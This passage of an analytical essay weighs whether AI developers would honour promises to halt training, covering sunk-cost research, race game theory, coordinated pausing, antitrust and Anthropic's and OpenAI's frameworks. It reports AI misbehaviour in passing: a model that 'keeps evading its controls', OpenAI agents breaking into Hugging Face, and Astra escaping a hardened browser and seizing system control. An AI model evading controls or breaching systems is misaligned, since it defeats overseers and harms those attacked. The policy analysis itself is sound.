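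Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found that participants who preferred the chosen option but had not made the choice themselves reinvested about as much as those who had. People usually prefer the option they choose, so responsibility may seem to matter only because those who made the choice still believe in it. If so, bringing in a new decision-maker who is equally enthusiastic about the model would not help. This may be why Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found only conditional support for separating the two decisions when they tested it in a working organisation.

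People may also continue because of how they weigh losses, even without pride or guilt. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, each additional loss hurts less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. Arkes and Blumer describe how Richard Thaler applied this to a man deciding whether to go to a football game in a blizzard. To use invented numbers, suppose that a loss of x feels as bad as √x, the storm is a loss of 16, and the game gives pleasure of 4. With a free ticket he is indifferent, because the storm feels like −4. If he paid 9 for the ticket, staying at home feels like −3. Going combines the two losses into one of 25, which feels like −5, and the game brings the total up to −1, so he goes. Similarly, a developer that has already lost a lot might treat a further risk too lightly, and a halt is unattractive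 because it turns a possible loss into a certain one.

Arkes and Blumer think people let past spending influence them because they dislike looking wasteful. They asked 89 students which of two identical TV dinners they would eat if they had to throw the other away. One had cost $3 and the other $5. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one.

The dislike of waste can also stop people from spending money they should spend. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt rival's press for only $10,000. The press was 50 percent faster than the company's own. If the company had just spent $200,000 on trucks, 77 percent of students would buy the press, compared with only 53 percent if it had just spent that money on another press. A developer might similarly hesitate to replace a monitoring system that it bought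 last month, even if a different one would catch more failures.

Persisting can also benefit the decision-maker. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, found that people trust decision-makers who escalate. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, found that people persist mainly to protect their reputations and relationships, and that escalation fades when there is no audience and nobody to let down. An executive who persists for this reason may be acting sensibly in their own interest, but against the interests of the company or the public.

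If executives carry on because they want to look reliable, a public promise to halt at a stated trigger could make the same motive favor stopping, since carrying on would break their word. A private promise would do much less. These experiments did not test this idea, because nobody in them had promised to stop.

The most striking stories of escalation come from large organisations, but these stories are hard to interpret. When the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Jeremiah Denton argued that ending a project in which the government had invested $1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. Arkes and Blumer open their paper with his words, but concede that he may have had other motives. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing cases are mostly organisational and probably have non-psychological causes, such as competition.

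### A nearly finished training run

If a training run costs $1 billion and produces a model worth $1.5 billion, a developer that halts before spending anything forfeits $0.5 billion of profit. A developer that halts after spending $0.9 billion forfeits $1.4 billion, because it needed to spend only another $0.1 billion to get the $1.5 billion model.

Now suppose an alarm indicates that finishing the model will do expected harm of $1 billion. At the start, the developer should halt, because the harm is greater than the $0.5 billion it stands to gain by finishing. Near the end it should continue, because it now stands to gain $1.4 billion. Its reason for continuing is that it has little left to spend, though an outsider might think it was swayed by the $0.9 billion it has already spent.

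A planner who counted all the harm would have made the same plan on the first day, to halt if this alarm came early and continue if it came late. That plan is still the best one when the alarm comes, so it isn't time-inconsistent. A rule that required a halt at any stage would waste $0.4 billion if the alarm came late.

Precommitment can help if the person who decides would choose differently from the planner. Two things could cause that. The decision-maker might bear only part of the harm, or might add the $0.9 billion already spent to the cost of halting. With $0.9 billion spent, each kind of decision-maker would halt only above a certain level of expected harm:

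| Decision-maker | Halts if expected harm is above |
|---|---|
| Counts all the harm and ignores past spending | $1.4 billion |
| Counts all the harm and also the $0.9 billion spent | $2.3 billion |
| Bears a quarter of the harm and ignores past spending | $5.6 billion |
| Bears a quarter of the harm and also counts the $0.9 billion | $9.2 billion |

If the expected harm is $2 billion, the planner would halt and the other three would not, so a binding rule would save $0.6 billion. At $1 billion, all four would rightly continue. In this example, bearing only a quarter of the harm distorts the decision much more than the sunk-cost fallacy does. Training executives to ignore past spending would lower the last figure from $9.2 billion to $5.6 billion, while making the company liable for all the harm would lower it to $2.3 billion.

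Sunk costs might also affect the estimates themselves. When Arkes and Blumer asked students how likely the radar-proof plane was to succeed financially, those with a project under way gave it a 41 percent chance on average, compared with 34 percent among those starting from nothing. If a developer overestimated the value of its model in the same proportion, it would think the model worth $1.8 billion and would halt only for harm above $1.7 billion. The developer could sincerely deny that past spending had influenced it. An outside estimate of the model's value would correct this error, but a reminder to ignore sunk costs probably wouldn't.

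The example also gives a reason, unrelated to psychology, to test for danger early. After $0.1 billion of spending, the planner would halt for any expected harm above $0.6 billion, but after $0.9 billion only for harm above $1.4 billion. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could therefore put off its tests. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before protesters could challenge a plant's licence. Finishing a nearly built plant may be the best choice left, just as building a dam is once people have built houses on a flood plain, so the reasoning he was counting on, which Arkes and Blumer call irrational, need not be. A rule about when tests must happen would deal with delayed testing better than a rule about what to do after a late alarm.

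So far the developer could only finish the run or abandon it. But it can often pause and resume later from a saved copy, which may be better than continuing at once. Suppose the expected harm of $1 billion is really a one-in-five chance of $5 billion. Near the end, continuing at once has an expected value of 1.4 − 1 = $0.4 billion. Suppose also that a pause costs $0.05 billion and lets staff find out for certain whether the danger is real. They then finish the run only if it is safe, so pausing has an expected value of 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.05 = $1.07 billion. Pausing would still be better than continuing at once if it cost $0.7 billion.

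Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, is often a good reason to persist. Someone who gives up on a late bus loses the chance that it is about to arrive. A developer with a saved copy can stop without losing that chance, so option value is a reason to pause and investigate unless the delay is very expensive or the investigation is unlikely to settle anything. It also suggests that a rule should first require a pause and an investigation, because a mistaken pause does less harm.

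### Do language models escalate?

A developer can use AI agents to watch other agents and recommend a halt, so it matters whether they have the same weakness. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 2,000 runs of Staw's task on o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. When a division that the model had chosen did badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, compared with $14.41 million when the division did well. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, to a failing division that a predecessor had chosen, whereas Staw's students gave more to failing divisions they had chosen themselves. The prompts kept the original dates and division names, though, and this famous experiment may have been in the model's training data.

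Barkett and colleagues then made the model an adviser to a vice-president. After bad results, it never supported a plan to put more money into the failing division, but it also supported only 12.6 percent of plans to move the money to the other division. Because it rejected nearly every plan after bad results, its refusals don't show that it can recognise a bad investment.

Two copies of the model escalated in 99.2 percent of cases when they discussed the investment as equals, but in 46.2 percent when one decided and the other only advised. In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, and it put an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget into that division. However, the prompt also said that the executive's stock options depended on the division, and that the executive was going through a divorce and paying for a child's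 college tuition. These details give the executive selfish reasons to keep funding the division, so the result is as much about conflicts of interest as about sunk costs.

Other researchers have found the bias in simpler settings. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring cognitive bias in language models, cites work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though the expected values favoured giving up. These results don't show whether AI monitors are generally better or worse than people at stopping. But they give a developer a reason to test the whole arrangement it plans to use, because a model that stops sensibly by itself may not do so after three rounds of discussion with a copy of itself.

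### From the classroom to a laboratory's emergency

Staw's students had to spend the whole $20 million and could only decide how to divide it, whereas an executive facing an alarm can halt the training run and spend nothing more on it. The students also had to act to escalate, by allocating new money, but a training run continues unless someone intervenes. Białek and colleagues note that the urge to do something after bad news can contribute to escalation. In an AI emergency, that urge might instead favour a halt.

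A more basic difference is that escalation research is about failing projects, where the bad news is that the division is losing money or that a rival has a better plane. A model that crosses a capability threshold may be a great commercial success, so its developer can be tempted to continue without deceiving itself about the project's prospects. The temptation comes from real future profits and from the danger falling largely on other people, which are the conditions in the third row of the table. The escalation experiments have little to do with that temptation. They are more relevant to a run that is going badly both commercially and in safety, such as one whose model performs poorly and keeps evading its controls.

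Choices about imaginary money may also be a poor guide to real ones. According to Białek and colleagues, the economists Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found the usual sunk-cost effect when participants responded to hypothetical stories, but a reverse effect when the same participants made actual choices. An executive has far more at stake than a student, including a career and perhaps a fortune in shares. This could strengthen the desire to justify a decision, but an executive also has lawyers, colleagues and time to think, which could weaken it. We can't tell from students' answers which influence is stronger.

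Studies of experienced managers are more relevant to AI halts. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers who had previously either persisted with a failing product or abandoned a promising one. The two kinds of mistake had different effects on the managers' later tendency to persist with failing projects. Similarly, staff at an AI company who once halted a run for a false alarm may respond differently to the next alarm.

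None of this gives a figure for how often a laboratory's leaders would continue despite a real danger, which is the number most needed in the case for a binding rule. Using the 85 percent who wanted to finish the plane would be a mistake. A developer could get a better estimate from its own staff by running a drill in which two groups of managers receive the same alarm, the same remaining cost and the same expected value for the finished model. One group would be told that the company had already spent $50 million, and the other that it had spent $900 million. Any difference in how many managers ordered a halt would be due to the sunk cost.

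## Does competition make a halt impossible to keep, and would a promise help?

Even if every manager in such a drill passed by giving no weight to money already spent, they might still refuse to halt the run because a rival would carry on and take their customers. Whether a promise made in advance would help depends on what that rival would do if it were sure the managers would keep it.

### Two kinds of race

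Take two developers, A and B, that are training similar models when an alarm suggests that both models are dangerous. The figures are invented. The two share business worth 10. If both halt or both continue, each gets 5, but if only one continues, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If either continues, each also expects to suffer harm of 2, because an accident would damage the whole industry. A second run adds nothing to that harm. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

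| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A continues | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does better by continuing, whether or not B halts. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B halts, and 3 instead of 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 3 each, although both would prefer to halt together and get 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A would have made the same choice before the alarm, so this isn't time inconsistency. If A commits to halting, B still continues because it prefers a payoff of 6 to 5, and A gets 0 instead of 3.

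Now raise the harm from 2 to 4:

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| A continues | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

Continuing alone now brings in 4, which is less than the 5 from a joint halt. Each developer would halt if it were sure the other would, but would continue if it expected the other to continue. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. If A visibly binds itself to halt, B's best reply is to halt too, so such a promise from one developer is enough to get both to halt.

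Without such a promise, A has to judge how likely B is to halt. Halting costs A 3 in lost business whatever B does, and prevents the harm only if B halts too. If p is the chance that B halts and H is the harm, A should halt when p × H is more than 3. If the harm is 4, A needs to be more than 75 percent sure that B will halt. If the harm is 12, A needs to be only a little more than 25 percent sure, so developers that fear a catastrophe can cooperate with much less trust.

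H includes only the harm a developer expects to bear itself, so a law that made developers pay for more of the damage to outsiders could turn the first table into the second.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks people are too quick to assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing therefore cuts the risk by 10 points if the rival is already rushing, but adds 40 points if it isn't. Carlsmith warns that a country which assumes its rival will rush may cause the race it fears.

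He also describes a rival that fits neither game because it doesn't believe in the danger. Such a developer would set the harm in the tables to zero. It would then expect 8 from continuing alone and 5 from either a joint halt or a joint race, so it would gain nothing from an agreement.

### Should one developer promise to halt alone?

Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also expects a long period in which a company can no longer make a good case that its models are safe, but can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that halted then would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit.

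He adds that the leading company is the most credible one to propose a halt. People may suspect a company that is behind of wanting a halt for its own benefit. But if the leader halts alone and falls behind, it may lose that credibility.

Karnofsky's other objection concerns honesty. When Anthropic's policy seemed to require a unilateral halt above certain capability thresholds, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were below them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. He is defending a change he pushed for, but his admission is more believable because it is awkward for his employer. It also suggests that a promise to halt unilaterally can weaken the testing it depends on.

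The argument for halting first is that a costly halt is more convincing than an essay, because a developer that thought the danger was slight would not give up the business. If A's halt persuades B that the harm is 4 rather than 2, B's best reply changes from continuing to halting. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be a credible signal, and he keeps a private list of circumstances that might justify one. But he objects to promising one in advance because he doubts he could define those circumstances well enough.

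In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a gentler way of leading by example. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company. A practice that attracts staff is also easier to copy than a halt that loses customers to a rival.

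Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model was a real but modest signal. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company could afford it. According to UA.News, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days before it announced the delay.

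There is little sign so far of how rivals will respond. OpenAI's leaders published a memo on the same day, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes it as arguing for limits that all developers would share. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, before Anthropic made the delay public, so those releases weren't a response to it.

Anthropic is also doing less on its own than it wants the law to require of everyone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve its successors, while Amodei wants a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days. A company might start small simply to see whether the idea works. But the difference is also what we would expect from the first table, because a long wait puts a developer at much less of a disadvantage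 when its rivals have to wait too.

### Do the rivals want to halt together?

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes its central claim that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

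The letter doesn't show whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, though Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treats it as evidence of the former. Developers would sign it just as readily in either game, because in both everyone prefers a joint halt to a joint race. Signing also required very little sacrifice. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a former Microsoft executive's objection: "They could just stop." They could, but in either table a developer that stops while its rival continues ends up 3 worse off.

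The people who signed also don't necessarily control their companies. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was full of doom. A promise from Meta would need the agreement of Zuckerberg, who doubts the danger.

### Conditional promises

A developer can promise to halt on condition that its rival also halts. Suppose that in the first table A binds itself to halt if B halts and to continue if B continues. B now gets 5 by halting and 3 by continuing, so it halts. Without the binding, A's promise would be time-inconsistent, because once B had halted, A would rather continue and get 6. B would foresee this and not halt. Kydland and Prescott's argument therefore does apply to a training run with no customers if a rival is deciding whether to rely on the promise.

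A also has to know whether B has halted. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers slow down together. It warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. The following week, OpenAI called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

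The example shows how good the monitoring must be. If B secretly continues, it gets 6 if A never notices and 3 if A finds out in time to resume. Halting honestly gives it 5, so B will comply if the chance of being caught in time is above one in three. But if an undetected run were worth 20 to B, that chance would have to be above 88 percent. A developer that expected the next model to decide the race would therefore have to be monitored very closely.

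Outside evaluators working inside each company could provide some of that. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic agreed to admit them without waiting for its rivals. But thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

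### Coordinated pausing

A more detailed plan for a joint halt dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
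3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, while the others take precautions where they need to.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold for stopping.

Because of the third step, a developer that reports a danger doesn't simply lose its lead to rivals with similar models. That should ease the pressure on testers that Karnofsky described.

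Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to bring this about. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or all hire the same auditor and agree to stop when it finds a danger in any of their models. Or a law could require them to stop. Alaga and Schuett eventually want a law, but they think the shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible. Under a contract, a developer might choose to pay the penalty and carry on. In the first table, a penalty of just over 1 would prevent that, but a larger prize for continuing would require a larger penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue.

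The scheme leaves open which models count as "similar", and a lot of money would depend on the answer. Developers might also misuse the trigger. A leading developer could report a false danger to delay its rivals, and if developers could choose their own auditors, one that was behind might arrange a failed test to catch up. Capabilities might also jump when training resumed if research into better methods had continued during the halt.

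*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes smaller steps that would each carry little risk and demand less trust. Every developer would delay its next frontier release by two weeks, and the minimum gap between releases would then grow by perhaps two weeks each time, up to a limit such as 12 or 24 weeks. Release dates are public, so cheating would be obvious, and the other developers could respond by shortening their own gaps. But the plan covers only public releases, so a developer could use the extra weeks to train a stronger model and use it internally.

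### Antitrust law

Joint promises already carry legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with it, but also cites the July letter. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation either, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

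Whether an agreement is legal depends largely on how a court classifies it. Holland & Knight explain that courts condemn some agreements between competitors, including those that do nothing but limit output, without weighing their benefits. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. A pact to slow capabilities could fall into the first group, but joint safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be easier to defend. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

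Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that two former US competition officials think companies need no exemption to work together on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins takes a similar view of joint testing, but thinks even the rule of reason offers only a weak defence for an agreement to slow innovation. The court had not ruled by 19 November. The voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September gave them no immunity.

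Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid an explicit agreement by each committing to pause without discussing it with the others, or by letting an auditor pass on the news of a failed test. The lawsuit casts some doubt on the first idea. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public messages as acceptance. If a court accepted this reading, conditional promises that companies published separately might also count as an agreement. A government order to halt would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another.

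### Which promises are worth making?

A developer should promise to halt alone only if its rivals would also halt once they believed the promise, or if it is far enough ahead to stop without being overtaken. Carlsmith calls the second option "burning a lead", and that halt can last only until rivals catch up. If the developer and its rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, it should promise to halt only if they do too, and they need a legal way to make that agreement and monitoring good enough to catch cheating. Neither promise will persuade a rival that sees no danger, so if the halt has to include that rival, it must be required by law.

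Some leaders may not want a joint halt either. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first is about competition, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. If he would, a conditional promise could help bring one about, but if he wouldn't, Anthropic would be unwilling to stop even without competition.

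Who needs to join a halt also depends on how long it would last. The economist Christian Catalini asked about the July letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. American companies could therefore agree among themselves to halt for several weeks without giving up the lead, but a year-long halt would probably need China to halt as well.

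## What became of the promises to halt that AI companies had already made?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to stop work under certain conditions without waiting for their rivals to agree. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, before it had said that any of its models met those conditions. OpenAI had promised to halt development at a level of danger it called "Critical", but in September 2026 it released a model two days after placing it at that level.

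### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework from any company, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined rising levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Until 2026, Anthropic told the public that it would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

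In its 2023 text, Anthropic made an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which it might loosen its own restrictions. Its example was a situation in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and in which AI could help with the defence.

Version 2 widened the exception to cover cases where another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. It no longer required that the other developer be malicious or that a catastrophe be near. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

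The 2023 wording would have required Anthropic to halt even if an ordinary rival carried on, but under version 2 that became a reason not to halt. In a close race, there is nearly always such a rival. The promise had become much like a promise to halt only if the others do, except that Anthropic alone decided whether that condition was met.

### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. According to Karnofsky, it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would be of little help to a novice trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the models were dangerous, but a precautionary trigger requires a company to act on doubt. More than nine months later, after much work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

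Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with such weapons. Besides researchers, this required the people who ran the production systems to install classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and with partners who offered the models on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published company goal got them to cooperate. He is less sure about security, where the policy led staff to concentrate on preventing model theft, perhaps at the expense of duller improvements.

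Anthropic never had to pause here, because its safeguards were ready. This is how Karnofsky had hoped if-then commitments would work, and it is decent evidence that they can speed up safety work when the target is achievable. He thinks the main incentive was to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal. If so, the success didn't depend on the threat of a halt, and we can't infer from it whether Anthropic would have carried one out.

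The next levels were out of reach. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and RAND, the research organisation whose security scale Anthropic uses, had written that the highest level on that scale was not yet possible for anyone. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could meet the standard by then only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

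### When crossing a threshold is expensive

A promised halt begins only when someone decides that a model has crossed the threshold, and at Anthropic the company itself made that decision. Karnofsky felt pressure to judge that models were below the thresholds because he thought the consequences of crossing one could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic while doing the public little good. He felt similar pressure to conclude that the safeguards would be good enough in time.

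An example with invented numbers shows how this can weaken a trigger. Suppose that overlooking a real crossing would do harm of 20, and that declaring one prevents the harm. If the safeguards are ready, a declaration causes a loss of 1, so it is worth making when the chance of a real crossing is above 5 percent. If a declaration means a long halt with a loss of 12, the chance has to be above 60 percent. It is reasonable to want better evidence when the loss from halting is larger. But a company that bears all of that loss and only a quarter of the harm would wait for a 20 percent chance in the first case and would never declare a crossing in the second, however strong the evidence.

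This complicates the first section's comparison between rules and discretion, which assumed that the alarm had already gone off. In that example, people with discretion carried on through 30 percent of real dangers. If a strict rule made assessors overlook more than 30 percent of the dangers they would otherwise have recognised, more dangers would get through than under discretion. This could happen without anyone lying, because an assessor who dreads the result can always ask for one more test.

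There is little evidence that this happened at Anthropic, since Karnofsky reports pressure but no wrong judgment. His account also supports a remedy Anthropic didn't choose, which is to keep the halt and let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment and turned the most demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would "strive to advance" these but would not adopt them alone. It kept its promise to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

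The new policy also removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, such a model would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold for automated research is higher: a model that can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Reaching it commits Anthropic only to pursuing goals in a published plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company says these goals are not "hard commitments".

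In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers public models and internal ones that pose significant additional risks, and gives the company's reasons for continuing. If those reasons rest partly on Anthropic adding little to the risk other developers already cause, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Karnofsky expects that being honest about danger will be easier when it doesn't trigger a halt. That seems right, but reporting that a model is highly dangerous would still embarrass the company selling it.

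Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving their own views, disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They think that openly dropping a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept was better than either alternative. If the company had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

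They still think something was lost. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they don't expect a Risk Report to cause the same reaction, even one that admits to an unacceptable risk. They also see a risk that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. And they think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They are calm partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. To readers like them, the promise had never been worth much, just as a central bank's promise of zero inflation is worth little to people who can work out what the bank will do.

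Other people did believe the policy was binding, and many of them call the change a broken promise. One critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another says people chose their careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment, but he is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen of who promised what and who relied on it.

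Anthropic can defend itself on the policy's wording. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and since version 2 the exception had been wide enough to cover nearly any halt. The critics' best reply is that if Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever its leaders thought a halt unwise, halting was at their discretion. Karnofsky answers that the revision took a year of hard work, so the company could hardly change the policy at will. A year's work and some angry readers are a real burden, but a small one compared with a halt that might have lasted for years.

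### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework "a living document". The version that mattered in 2026 was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

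- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model "until we have specified safeguards and security controls standards" fit for the Critical level. Although this wording mentions only specifying standards, the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while the model is still in development, so writing a standard would not be enough to end the halt. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards suffice, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the halt looks like a stopgap for rules that the company had not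 yet written.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI left itself room to respond to rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if another lab had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework is stricter than this suggests, because it lets the company lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

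OpenAI faced an easier test in February 2026, when it first treated a model, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards but no halt. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released the model without keeping its own commitments and had therefore broken California's AI safety law. That law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law discourages companies from breaking voluntary promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

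### From 7 August to 3 September 2026

The model that reached Critical was Astra. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The following four weeks went like this:

| Date | OpenAI's judgment of Astra | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
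| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Internal work on Astra stops where it doesn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Many Astra workloads and the largest planned training run are still on hold |
| 28 August | Cannot rule out Critical | The large training run restarts |
| 1 September | Critical, with safeguards good enough for release | Some small experimental runs are still on hold |
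| 3 September | Critical | Release begins |

The evidence for the Critical label was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also chained several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI plainly did something to keep its promise. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security rules, and estimates that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. The framework was not the only cause of the disruption, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra.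 Since the two causes overlapped, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the Critical threshold alone would have slowed it.

But OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development. On 7 August Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework used the word "halt". OpenAI could argue that this applied only to a model it had definitely found to be Critical. It announced that finding on 1 September, in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading the duty to halt had lapsed by the time outsiders knew it applied. OpenAI could argue instead that the new security rules of 7 August were the missing standard, and that work which met them could continue. Both readings are defensible, and it is a weakness in the promise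 that they are so easy to find.

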